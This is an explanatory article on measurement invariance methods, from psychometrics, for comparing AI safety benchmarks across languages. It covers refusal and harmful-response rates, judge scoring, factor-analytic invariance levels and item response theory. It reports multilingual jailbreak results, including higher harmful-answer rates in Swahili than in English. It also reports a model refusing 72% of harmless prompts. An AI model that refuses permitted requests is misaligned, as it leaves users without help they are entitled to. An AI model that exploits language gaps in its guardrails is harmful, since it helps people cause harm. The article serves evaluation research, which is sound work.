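# Measurement invariance methods for comparing AI safety metrics across languages

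## What a refusal rate in one language measures

A test has measurement invariance when test-takers with the same level of the attribute being measured have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to. Cross-cultural psychologists check for it before they compare, say, average anxiety scores in Germany and Korea, because translation can change a questionnaire's meaning. Researchers began applying the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly in 2026. They give a model harmful requests, or prompts, in several languages and count how often it refuses and how often it complies.

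Suppose that in such a test a model gives harmful answers to 5% of the prompts in English and to 12% of the same prompts in Swahili. The model may be less safe in Swahili. It is also possible that the Swahili prompts sound more innocent or more blatant than the English ones, that the model misunderstood some of them, or that whoever scored the answers made more mistakes in Swahili. Any of these problems could produce the gap or hide a larger one.

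The numbers above are invented, but they are close to real results. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 100 harmful English prompts and their human-corrected translations into seven African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts in English and 11% in Swahili.

With only 100 prompts and one answer to each, chance could also explain the gap between 5% and 12%. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval around that gap runs from about −1 to +15 percentage points. With 315 prompts, it runs from about 3 to 11. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of them. Adding prompts reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't correct the error from a prompt that means something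 else in Swahili.

### How a rate comes about

The harmful-response rate, which papers mostly call the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge scores as harmful. The judge can be a person but is usually another language model. Measuring the rate takes five steps: someone chooses the prompts, someone translates them, the model answers them, the judge scores the answers, and the researcher averages the scores.

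*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations, each a model at a particular sampling setting, on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 5 (a safe refusal) down to 1 (unsafe), with 0 for an invalid answer. The paper then counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe and scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe, and treated the zeros, 0.7% of the total, as missing.

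Three years earlier, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced MultiJail, scored answers to the same prompts differently. It used Google Translate to put the models' answers into English, then had GPT-4 classify them as unsafe, safe or invalid. The Swahili rates from 2023 and 2026 therefore reflect different scoring methods as well as different models.

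Every step in measuring a refusal rate affects the result, including the choice of prompts. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the hostility of the 315 MultiJail prompts, it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One of the prompts is a request for help stopping criminals from using the writer's credit card details online, and a model that answers it helpfully has done nothing wrong.

The averaging matters at least as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which one method got a single try per prompt and the other got 392, with a success recorded if any of the 392 answers was harmful. With the same model, a prompt that draws a harmful answer in 1% of tries would count as a success 1% of the time under the first rule and about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²) under the second.

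They argue more broadly that a published rate estimates the probability that a system misbehaves on the kind of request one cares about, judged by the standard one actually holds. Comparing two rates is valid only if those underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability well.

### Refusing is not the opposite of harming

Some researchers count refusals instead. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), for example, measures how far refusal carries over from English to Somali. The refusal rate and the harmful-response rate don't always add up to one, so neither can stand in for the other, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *TukaBench* show. The judge there labelled each response harmful, refused, or deflected, the last for answers that neither help nor refuse.

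| Gemini 3.1 Pro, share of answers | English | Average of six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Refused | 76.0% | 53.6% |
| Deflected | 21.9% | 44.0% |

The model's refusal rate is 22 points lower outside English, but its harmful-response rate is almost the same. Deflected answers explain the discrepancy, because they count as neither refusals nor harmful responses.

*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a deflection in which a model, asked in Kannada for help with a phishing email, replied that Kannada is a Dravidian language and that Karnataka is known for its silk and sandalwood. In that study, a judge answered two separate yes-or-no questions, whether the model refused and whether it produced something harmful. In Hindi, the judge marked 43.8% of answers as refusals and 6.1% as harmful, which leaves half in neither class. Shukla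 and colleagues read this as a breakdown specific to Indian languages, but their English figures, 39.3% and 4.7%, leave even more answers unclassified (56%). An answer can also get a yes to both questions, because it can look like a refusal and still supply the harmful information, as *AfriGuard* (2026) points out.

How much of the middle ground is plain incomprehension seems to depend heavily on the model. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) audited the non-harmful answers of four small open models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Of these answers, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% cited language difficulties or were unusable. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on the Grok models, the one family in their sample where they suspected the problem, and found incomprehension in 2.2% of cases. Deflection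 can also have other causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the time in English, where the language can hardly have been the obstacle.

Incomprehension can also raise or lower the harmful-response rate. The small models that Nawal and colleagues tested gave fewer harmful answers in lower-resource languages (those with little text on the web), and the decrease was mainly on requests the models had failed to understand. A model that understands the task but misses the signs of bad intent could just as well give more harmful answers.

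Restricting the comparison to prompts that the model demonstrably understood is a natural remedy, but it changes the sample, because a prompt's wording affects whether the model understands it. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that Gemini, when asked to restate the content of each prompt, succeeded fully on 70.4% of them. The paper treats the restricted comparison as a side check.

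### The trait behind the answers

The 315 prompts matter only as a measure of something more general, an AI model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. They cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from the pattern of answers. The quantity that their statistical model infers is the latent trait. Each question on the test is an item, and whoever answers is a test-taker. Here the items are prompts and the test-takers are AI models.

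A construct needs a definition before anyone can ask whether a test measures it, and definitions in this field are shaky. Bean and colleagues found that nearly half of the benchmarks that defined their target used a contested definition, and they give "harmlessness" as an example. It is also unclear what a refusal rate measures. Akinode and colleagues also tested 100 harmless prompts, and GPT-5.2 refused 72% of them in English. A model like that will refuse many harmful prompts too, but part of its refusal rate on them reflects a readiness to refuse almost anything that sounds dangerous.

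With these terms in place, measurement invariance across languages takes one line:

P(answer | trait, language) = P(answer | trait)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". "Answer" is the score an answer receives, such as safe or harmful. "Trait" is the model's level on the latent trait, and "language" is the language of the test. The left side is the probability that a model with a certain trait level gets a certain score when tested in a certain language. The right side leaves the language out. If the two sides are equal, then for someone who already knows the model's trait level, knowing the test language doesn't help predict its score.

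D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021), in *Scale length does matter*, write the same condition as P(**X** | **η**, **g**) = P(**X** | **η**), where **X** is the whole set of item scores, **η** (eta) the latent trait or traits, and **g** the group. The equality has to hold for the full pattern of answers, at every level of the trait. When a single item violates the equality, psychometricians call this differential item functioning. They also divide the requirement into three levels of increasing strictness.

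The equation requires that language affect the answers only through the trait, so scores can still differ between languages. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* draws this reading from the general definition by the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh. If a model really is less inclined to decline harmful requests in Swahili, an invariant test would show a lower trait level and a higher harmful-response rate, and the comparison would be sound.

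### A real difference or a biased instrument

The worry is much older than language models. It arose in factor analysis, which explains correlations among test scores by a small number of unobserved variables. According to *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), factor analysts knew of the problem early on but could properly test for it only from 1971, when Karl Jöreskog extended the method to several groups at once. Large cross-national surveys such as the World Values Survey then made it a practical problem.

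Leitgöb and colleagues use the example of attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States, measured by agreement with three statements: that a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival, and encourage them to come. If the averages differ, Germans and Americans may have different attitudes, or the questionnaire may have caused the difference because one of the statements carries a different weight or tone in German.

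The 5% and the 12% can arise in either way. For example, 100 models might each be either cautious or lax in a given language. On the English test, a cautious model gives harmful answers 2% of the time and a lax one 22%. If 85 models are cautious in English and 15 are lax, the average is 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 22% = 5%.

Suppose first that the Swahili test works exactly like the English one, but 35 of the models that are cautious in English are lax in Swahili. The split is then 50 to 50, and the average is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 22% = 12%. Invariance holds, and the gap between the languages reflects a real difference in how cautious the models are.

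Suppose instead that no model changes its disposition, but harmful intent is harder to detect in the translated prompts, or the judge wrongly marks more responses as harmful. Cautious models get a harmful score 9% of the time and lax ones 29%, so the average is 0.85 × 9% + 0.15 × 29% = 12%. Invariance fails because a cautious model's chance of a harmful score depends on the language, and the gap between languages doesn't reflect a difference in the models' dispositions.

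The two averages are identical, so telling the two cases apart requires the answers to individual prompts and an assumption about which prompts work alike in both languages. Translation can change which prompts are harder than others. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) estimated how hard each of 250 translated arithmetic problems was for about 100 models, separately in 11 languages. The difficulty rankings in German and Russian correlated at 0.72, but those in French and Telugu correlated at only 0.19. These problems tested ability rather than safety, but the arithmetic was the same in every language, and the difficulty rankings of requests full of slang and local references would probably be no more consistent.

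Bias can also hide real differences, as Leitgöb and colleagues stress. Gemini's figures of 2.1% and 2.4% may be an example, if some of the deflected answers would have been harmful had the model followed the request.

Whether a model's failure to understand prompts biases its refusal rate depends on the construct being measured. If the construct is how firmly the model declines harmful requests, misunderstood prompts distort the result. A regulator who asks how much harmful help Swahili speakers can get from the model today may find the raw rate sufficient, provided the prompts resemble what people type and the judge is accurate.

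### Two uses of a rate

People use multilingual safety rates in two ways, and invariance bears on each differently. The first is to compare languages that researchers have tested, for example to find out whether a model is less safe in Swahili than in English. Psychologists built invariance tests for this kind of comparison. English is not always the safer language. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest failure rate in English.

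The second is to extrapolate, as when a developer with results in ten languages wants to make a claim about an eleventh. Zhang and colleagues tried this by leaving out one language at a time and predicting its results from the others. But the equation above covers only the languages included in it, so it can hold for ten languages and fail when an eleventh is added. The untested languages are also not a random sample. Akinode and colleagues left out the African languages with the fewest resources because they could not count on finding translators and annotators, and they expect that their results understate the problems in those languages.

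## The three levels of invariance in cross-cultural research

Nobody can observe a trait, so nobody can check directly whether people with equal traits have equal chances of each answer. Researchers first need a model of how the trait produces the answers. For questionnaires they mostly use the multi-group factor model, which treats each answer as a straight-line function of the trait plus some error:

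y = ν_g + λ_g × η + ε

Here y is one person's answer to one item, such as a 1-to-7 rating of how far a country should welcome immigrants, and η (eta) is that person's level on the trait. The intercept ν (nu) is the expected answer when the trait level is 0. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the answer and averages zero. Each item has its own intercept and loading, and the subscript g allows both to differ between groups.

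Averaging over everyone in a group removes the error:

average answer = ν_g + λ_g × average trait

The average answer therefore depends on the item as well as on the people. Suppose countries A and B both have an average trait level of 1 and a loading of 0.8, but the intercept is 2.0 in A and 1.6 in B. The average answer is 2.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 in A and 1.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 in B, even though the average trait levels are equal. An analyst who wrongly assumed equal intercepts would divide the gap of 0.4 by the loading and report that the countries differ by half a unit on the trait. The intercepts might differ because a translator chose a stronger verb, or because people in one country are reluctant to agree strongly.

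### What each level holds equal

Researchers test for invariance in steps, each adding a restriction. Steenkamp and Baumgartner (1998) set out such a sequence for marketing researchers and applied it to data from Belgium, Great Britain and Greece on consumer ethnocentrism, the belief that people should not buy foreign goods. They held that the level of invariance a study needs depends on the comparisons it aims to make.

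Under configural invariance, the same items reflect the same traits in every group. An item clearly connected to a trait in one group is clearly connected to it in all of them, although the strength of the connection may vary. In the German-American example, configural invariance would fail if Germans' answers to all three statements rose and fell together while Americans treated the statement about encouraging immigrants to come as a separate question about jobs.

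If only configural invariance holds, scores cannot be compared across countries. A trait such as friendliness to immigrants has no natural unit or zero point, so the analyst has to choose them, for example by setting the trait's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 within each country. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the person's own country, so we cannot tell whether a German or an American with that score is friendlier to immigrants.

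Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. One unit of the trait then moves the answer by the same number of points in every country, which gives the trait a common unit. The zero points can still differ, just as Celsius and Kelvin thermometers show the same rise in temperature but different readings. Differences within a group can be compared across countries because the intercept cancels out. If older and younger Germans have average trait levels of 2 and 1 and the loading is 0.8, their average answers differ by (ν + 0.8 × 2) − (ν + 0.8 × 1) = 0.8, whatever ν is. If the loading in the United States were only 0.4, the same one-unit difference between older and younger Americans would appear as 0.4 points, and age would seem to matter half as much there.

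The same reasoning applies to relations between the trait and other variables. Leitgöb and colleagues allow comparisons only of covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients, such as the change in attitude per year of age. Correlations need more care, because they also depend on how widely people in each country vary. Attitude could change by the same amount per year of age in two countries, yet correlate more strongly with age in one of them.

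Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. The trait then has a common zero as well as a common unit, and a difference in average answers can only come from a difference in the average trait. Any comparison of trait averages needs this level, whether the trait is anxiety in Germany and Korea or the caution of AI models in English and Swahili.

Some researchers also require equal error variances, which they call strict invariance. If the error variance is larger in one country, individual answers there scatter more widely around the same line, but the averages don't change. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this test because it has no direct consequence for comparing averages or relations between traits. The general definition of invariance still requires equal error variances, because a person with a given trait level is more likely to give an extreme answer where the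 error variance is larger.

### Fitting the models

For each level, researchers fit a separate model to the same data. Software estimates the intercepts, loadings and error variances that bring the model's predicted item averages, variances and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones in all groups. The models are nested, meaning that each is a special case of the less restrictive one before it, so adding a restriction cannot improve the fit.

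*Invariance analyses in large-scale studies* (van de Vijver, Avvisati and colleagues, 2019), an OECD working paper, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It uses three questions from the European Social Survey about which immigrants people would allow into the country. The groups compared are the seven rounds of the survey in France between 2002 and 2014, rather than different countries, with 12,981 respondents in total.

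Three items yield 3 averages, 3 variances and 3 covariances per round, or 63 figures over seven rounds. The configural model estimates 3 intercepts, 3 loadings and 3 error variances in each round, so it also has 63 parameters. It therefore fits perfectly whatever the French answered, and the configural level is assumed here rather than tested. The metric model uses the same loadings in every round but lets the variance of the trait differ between rounds. It has 51 parameters and therefore 12 degrees of freedom (63 figures minus 51 parameters). The scalar model also uses the same intercepts in every round but lets the average of the trait differ, which gives it 39 parameters and 24 degrees of freedom.

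*Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* rechecked 302 invariance tests from 128 studies and found incorrect degrees of freedom in about a quarter of the articles, mostly at the metric and scalar steps. These researchers probably fitted a different model from the one they described, so the level of invariance they reported may also be wrong. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers accept the configural model without testing it properly, and that errors in it carry over because every later model builds on it.

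If two countries differ by 0.4 on a single item, the scalar test can't tell whether the gap comes from the intercept or from the trait. With several items, the pattern of the gaps helps to separate the two, because a real difference in the trait shows up on every item in proportion to its loading. Suppose the loadings are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and country A is half a unit higher on the trait. Its average answers should then be higher by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the gaps are instead 0.4, 0 and 0, no single difference in the trait can produce them, and the scalar model will fit badly.

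The test can't detect a bias that shifts the intercepts in proportion to the loadings. If the intercepts themselves differ by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the data look exactly as they would after a real half-unit difference, and the scalar model fits perfectly. When all the loadings are about the same size, a bias that shifts every item by about the same amount has this effect. A general habit of agreeing with statements could cause such a shift on a questionnaire, and so could a judge who is harsher on every answer in one language. A good fit is therefore much weaker evidence against a bias common to all items than against biases that affect some items more than others.

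### How much worse is too much

Researchers have used several rules to decide when a fit has become too poor. These rules can disagree, as they did in the French example and in *Creativity as a Means to Well-Being in Times of COVID-19 Pandemic*, which compared answers from three countries to a questionnaire on six traits.

| Data and level | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
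| France, seven rounds: configural | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | – |
| France, seven rounds: metric | 79.5 | 12 | 0.997 | 0.021 |
| France, seven rounds: scalar | 232.6 | 24 | 0.990 | 0.026 |
| Three countries: configural | 3,481.6 | 1,842 | 0.928 | 0.043 |
| Three countries: metric | 3,662.7 | 1,904 | 0.922 | 0.044 |
| Three countries: scalar | 4,662.5 | 1,966 | 0.881 | 0.054 |

Chi-square measures the distance between model and data, and the traditional rule tests whether it increases significantly when restrictions are added. If the restrictions are true, chi-square should rise by roughly the number of degrees of freedom gained. In France, the scalar step added 12 degrees of freedom and raised chi-square by 153, when a rise of about 21 was enough to reject equal intercepts at the 5% level.

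Chi-square grows with the number of respondents, so with nearly 13,000 of them, even small differences between intercepts become significant. If the survey had reached only a twentieth as many people, about 650, the same differences would have been expected to raise chi-square by about 19, and the test would probably not have rejected equal intercepts.

For this reason researchers turned to two indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model's misfit against that of a baseline model in which the items have nothing to do with each other. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the misfit per degree of freedom and per respondent:

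CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² is chi-square, df is the degrees of freedom, N is the number of respondents, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline model. A perfect fit gives a CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0. For the French metric model, the second formula gives √[(79.46 − 12) / (12 × 12,980)] = 0.021, as in the table. A common guideline for a single model, which van de Vijver and colleagues repeat, is a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06.

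Researchers judge invariance by how much model fit worsens from one level to the next. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) proposed treating the loss of fit as trivial if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01, even when the chi-square test is significant. Chen (2007) kept that limit and added that the RMSEA should rise by less than 0.015. (The OECD paper gives Chen's RMSEA limit as 0.03, twice the original figure.) These limits are for samples of more than 300. For smaller samples, Chen suggested limits of 0.005 for the CFI and 0.010 for the RMSEA.

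By these rules, the French data pass both steps. The CFI falls by 0.003 and then by 0.007, and the RMSEA rises by only 0.005 at the scalar step. The three-country data pass the metric step, but at the scalar step the CFI falls by 0.041, four times the limit, while the RMSEA rises by 0.010, which is within its limit. The RMSEA changes little, even though the misfit (χ² − df) grows by about half, because it divides the misfit by nearly 2,000 degrees of freedom, most of which have nothing to do with the intercepts. *Creativity as a Means to Well-Being* followed the CFI and reported that metric invariance held but scalar invariance did not. Its configural model had a CFI of 0.928, already below the 0.95 guideline.

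The limits come from simulations. A researcher simulates a population in which invariance holds, draws many random samples from it, fits the models to each and records how far the CFI falls by chance. Sokolov (2019), for example, based critical values on the point below which only 2.5% of such results lie, averaged over many simulated conditions. A limit set this way keeps false alarms rare, but it doesn't guarantee that a questionnaire that passes has little bias. The French data passed the metric step by a wide margin and the scalar step by a smaller one. Yet when van de Vijver and colleagues compared the rounds parameter by parameter, using a method called alignment, they identified 5 of the 21 intercepts as different.

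The limits also depend on the simulations used to set them. Cheung and Rensvold simulated two groups, as did Chen, but international surveys compare dozens. Rutkowski and Svetina (2014) repeated the simulations with 10 and 20 groups and concluded that the usual limits were too tight for the metric step. They proposed allowing the CFI to fall by 0.02 and the RMSEA to rise by 0.03 at that step, but kept a limit of 0.01 on both for the scalar step. Sokolov, also working on comparisons of many groups, arrived at a CFI limit of 0.02 for the scalar step, which permits comparing averages. A questionnaire whose CFI falls by 0.015 at the scalar step would therefore pass under Sokolov's limit but fail under Rutkowski and Svetina's.

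### Items with only two answers

The straight-line model suits ratings on a long scale. It can't be right for an item with two possible answers, because a straight line eventually predicts a probability above 1 or below 0. Researchers instead imagine a continuous leaning behind each answer, equal to λ × η + ε, and assume that a person answers yes when the leaning exceeds a threshold τ (tau). If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma), then

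P(yes | η) = Φ[(λ_g × η − τ_g) / σ_g]

where Φ (phi) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. The threshold does the work of the intercept, with the sign reversed: a higher threshold makes a yes less likely at every level of the trait. Scalar invariance now requires equal thresholds.

In the earlier example, suppose the loading is 0.8, the error's standard deviation is 1, everyone's trait level is 1, and the threshold is 0.8 in country A and 1.2 in country B. The share of people answering yes is then Φ(0) = 50% in A and Φ(−0.4) = 34.5% in B, even though the trait doesn't differ. If everyone's trait level were 3, the shares would be 94.5% and 88.5%. The same shift in the threshold produces a gap of 15.5 points in the middle of the scale and 6 points near the top, so the gap between two percentages doesn't reliably indicate the size of the bias behind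 it.

Item response theory, which is common in educational testing, uses almost the same curve but gives its parameters different names. The loading corresponds to the item's discrimination. The threshold divided by the loading is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which yes and no are equally likely. In the example, the difficulty is 1 in country A and 1.5 in country B.

With two-answer items, unlike ratings, doubling an item's loading (λ), threshold (τ) and error standard deviation (σ) together leaves the probability of a yes unchanged. Analysts therefore can't tell from the answers alone whether an item is more strongly connected to the trait in one group or just has less error there. They handle this by fixing σ at 1, often in every group, so an apparent difference in loadings may really be a difference in error.

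Researchers also test invariance in different orders when answers fall into a few categories. *Measurement invariance across age, gender, ethnicity, and psychopathology*, on a questionnaire about psychotic-like experiences in children, lists equal loadings, then equal thresholds, then equal error variances. *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18 (BSI-18)*, on a checklist of psychological distress, restricts thresholds first. The label "metric" or "weak" can therefore refer to different sets of restrictions in different papers.

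When a judge scores AI answers as safe or harmful, each item has only two possible values, and the usual cutoffs for CFI and RMSEA may not apply. The simulations by Cheung and Rensvold and by Chen used continuous responses and only two groups, so applying their cutoffs to safe-or-harmful scores in ten languages goes beyond the simulated cases in both respects.

### The record in human surveys

When studies compare many countries, metric invariance often holds but scalar invariance often doesn't. Van de Vijver and colleagues describe this as common in large surveys, including PISA and the OECD's surveys of teachers (TALIS) and adult skills (PIAAC). Leitgöb and colleagues write that survey data rarely support full invariance (equality for every item), even though survey organisations work hard to make their questions comparable. They give no overall failure rate, and one would mean little because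 the result depends on how many groups a study compares.

The number of groups matters partly because each added group adds restrictions to the model. PISA grew from 28 countries in 2000 to well over 70. For a three-item scale in 70 countries, the scalar step adds 2 × 69 = 138 restrictions to the metric model, all of which must hold exactly. According to van de Vijver and colleagues, freeing the few worst items is seldom enough in surveys of this size, because most or all items would need their own values in some country. They also say that the reasons for a poor fit are usually hard to find. The items may really work differently across countries, or the test may be picking up differences too small to matter.

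Scalar invariance can also fail with few groups, as the three-country study shows. *Eastern African expressions of suffering* tested a new inventory of trauma symptoms, written for the region, in four East African countries. It reports full metric invariance but only partial scalar invariance (equal intercepts for some items but not all), achieved with five items. Equal error variances failed clearly, with the CFI dropping from 0.93 to 0.88. The metric result is less secure than it sounds, because McDonald's non-centrality index fell by 0.02 at that step, more than the study's limit of 0.01. The CFI fell from 0.95 to 0.94, but because these values are given to only two decimals, the true fall could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02.

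Results tend to look different when the groups answer in the same language. The study of the distress checklist used a representative German sample and compared men with women, and people above and below the median age of 53. All levels of invariance held, including equal error variances, and the CFI never changed by more than 0.001 from one step to the next. The RMSEA improved from 0.036 to 0.027 in the comparison of men and women, which can happen when restrictions add degrees of freedom and barely worsen fit. The French survey rounds also passed by the CFI and RMSEA rules. Translation may well explain part of the difference between these results and the international ones, but the studies also differ in their items and in how many groups they compared, and countries differ in more than language.

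Published invariance results cover only the questionnaires that researchers chose to test. Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed 269 invariance tests from 126 articles. Leitgöb and colleagues report that such tests have become much more common in recent years, but Davidov, Meuleman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement Equivalence in Cross-National Research*, concluded that only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences check for invariance before comparing groups, particularly in sociology and political science. Researchers who do check have probably also taken more care over their items. If so, scalar invariance would fail even more often among untested questionnaires.

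## Applying the levels when the test-takers are AI models

To use these levels in AI safety, researchers keep the same statistics but treat AI models as the test-takers. Prompts are the items, languages are the groups, and a safe answer counts as correct. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this scheme to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks but did not compare languages.

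The levels can be applied to AI models even if the models do not resemble people. A textbook by the Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the same equation describes both because their data have the same form, pass-or-fail answers to items of varying difficulty. Deciding what should count as a pass is harder. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) draws the same parallel between exams and AI benchmarks but leaves out safety tests, because the right answer on those depends on context and values. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether a model should list poisonous household chemicals.

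### What counts as a test-taker

Some early studies took both their questionnaires and their statistical methods from research on people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, examined whether a 60-item personality questionnaire measures the same traits in language models as in people. When they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the questions without further instructions, the models answered most items the same way every time, leaving too little variation for factor analysis. They therefore had each model play 100 short personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga daily, and treated each persona as a respondent.

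The language models' answers did not follow the five personality traits that psychologists find in people. With the full five-trait model, the CFI was at most 0.58 for GPT-4 and lower for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the usual minimum is 0.95. Human answers to a similar questionnaire also fell short, reaching 0.71 with such a model. But a more elaborate model, whose fit to human answers is roughly acceptable, could not be estimated from the language models' answers.

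Sühr and colleagues could not begin a multi-group test of invariance because they had no factor model that fitted. An analysis that relied only on Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how consistently people answer related items, could have missed the problem. Alpha was 0.94 for Llama 2 in one set-up, which is normally considered excellent.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a later paper first posted in 2025, that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build tests for AI instead. Refusal benchmarks are already tests of this kind. But they also warn that researchers cannot assume invariance even between language models, because developers fine-tune them on different data. Suppose one developer had trained its models on the English MultiJail prompts, which have been public since 2023. Those models would refuse the English prompts more often than their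 general caution predicts, so comparing their English and Swahili refusal rates would be misleading, while the same comparison for other developers' models would not be affected.

Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a language model as one individual or as a population from which each answer is drawn, and this choice determines the sample size.

### The same model in every language

In a multilingual safety test, the same models answer in every language, so the language groups are repeated measurements of the same test-takers. In a survey of Germans and Koreans, the groups contain different people, and their average anxiety could differ because one sample happened to include more old people. Sample composition can't explain a difference between English and Swahili safety scores, because both samples contain exactly the same models.

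Standard multi-group analysis treats the language groups as independent samples, but the same models are tested in each language. A model that is lax in English is probably lax in Swahili too, and leaving out this correlation gives the wrong uncertainty for the difference between the two languages. The analysis has to link each model's answers across languages.

When the same models take a test in two languages, a gap between the results can come from the models' traits as well as from the test, because a model can be more cautious in one language than in another. Developers may have done most of their safety training in English, for example. The data of Zhang and colleagues suggest that caution does vary by language. They ranked their 61 configurations by harmful-response rate over all ten languages and again by estimated trait, which in their model means the trait in English. The two rankings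 differed by ten places or more for 43% of the configurations. Within any single language, rankings by rate and by that language's own trait agreed closely.

A model therefore needs a separate trait level for each language, which makes a gap between languages much harder to interpret.

### The two-parameter model

For answers that are either safe or harmful, most of this research uses the two-parameter model from item response theory:

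P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's trait level, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A model whose trait level equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering safely, since σ(0) = 0.5. A larger a makes the chance rise more steeply as θ increases.

Metric invariance requires each prompt to have the same discrimination in every language. Scalar invariance also requires each prompt to have the same difficulty. The formula assumes configural invariance because it uses a single trait to explain the answers in each language.

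Prompts differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a simpler model in which all prompts discriminate equally and rejected it on all eight benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold. *Position* (2025), a different paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with the same raw score can therefore receive different trait estimates. A harmful answer lowers the estimate more when the prompt sharply separates safe models from unsafe ones than when both behave much alike on it.

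The table shows how failures at the two levels affect a single prompt. In English it has a = 1 and b = 0.

| Model's trait level | Safe in English | Safe if a falls to 0.5 | Safe if b falls to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 68% | 92% |
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 27% |

If the discrimination falls to 0.5, metric invariance fails. The safe model at θ = 2 drops from 88% to 73%, and the unsafe one at θ = −2 rises from 12% to 27%, although neither model has changed. Comparing only averages would miss this, because the average of the two models stays at 50% while the gap between them shrinks from 76 percentage points to 46. In real tests, most models are on the safe side of most prompts, so a loss of discrimination lowers nearly all of their scores and can look like a loss of safety.

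Scalar invariance fails if the difficulty falls from 0 to −1, perhaps because the translator chose a blunter word that makes the bad intent easier to spot. The model at θ = 1.5 then answers safely 92% of the time instead of 82%, and its harmful-response rate falls by more than half even though its caution hasn't changed.

### A shift that answers cannot reveal

As with questionnaires, a change that affects every item alike can go undetected. In the two-parameter model, the proof takes one line.

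Let θ be a model's trait in Swahili and b a prompt's difficulty in Swahili. Now add the same constant c to every model's Swahili trait and to every prompt's Swahili difficulty:

(θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b

The probability of a safe answer depends only on this difference between the trait and the difficulty, so no prediction changes for any model or prompt. The two explanations therefore fit any data equally well, and more models, prompts or answers per prompt would not help distinguish them.

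The invented rates from the start, 5% harmful in English and 12% in Swahili, illustrate the problem. Suppose a model has a trait level of 3 in English and the prompts have a = 1 and b = 0.

| Explanation | Trait level | Difficulty of every prompt | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Swahili: the model is less safe | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| Swahili: the whole test is harder | 3 | 1 | 12% |
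| Swahili: the model is safer, but the test is much harder | 4 | 2 | 12% |

The same holds for discrimination. Halving a for every prompt in a language has the same effect as halving every trait level and every difficulty, because 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1 × (1 − 0). The metric failure in the earlier example would be visible only if some prompts lost more discrimination than others.

An analyst has to add an assumption to get any estimates. Setting the average trait level equal in both languages attributes the whole common shift to the test, whereas setting the average difficulty equal attributes it to the models. The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fit includes both a trait shift for each model and a difficulty for each language, and sets only the English values to zero, so its other assumptions have to determine how the common shift is divided between trait and difficulty.

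The models' answers show how models differ in their response to a language. If one model's trait falls by 1.0 from English to Swahili and another's falls by 0.4, adding the same constant c to both changes leaves the difference of 0.6 intact. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the Grok models gave harmful answers 22.0% of the time in English and 14.7% in Swahili, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. A uniform shift in difficulty would push both families in the same direction, so it cannot explain this contrast on its own. The Swahili test could still be easier or harder for all models.

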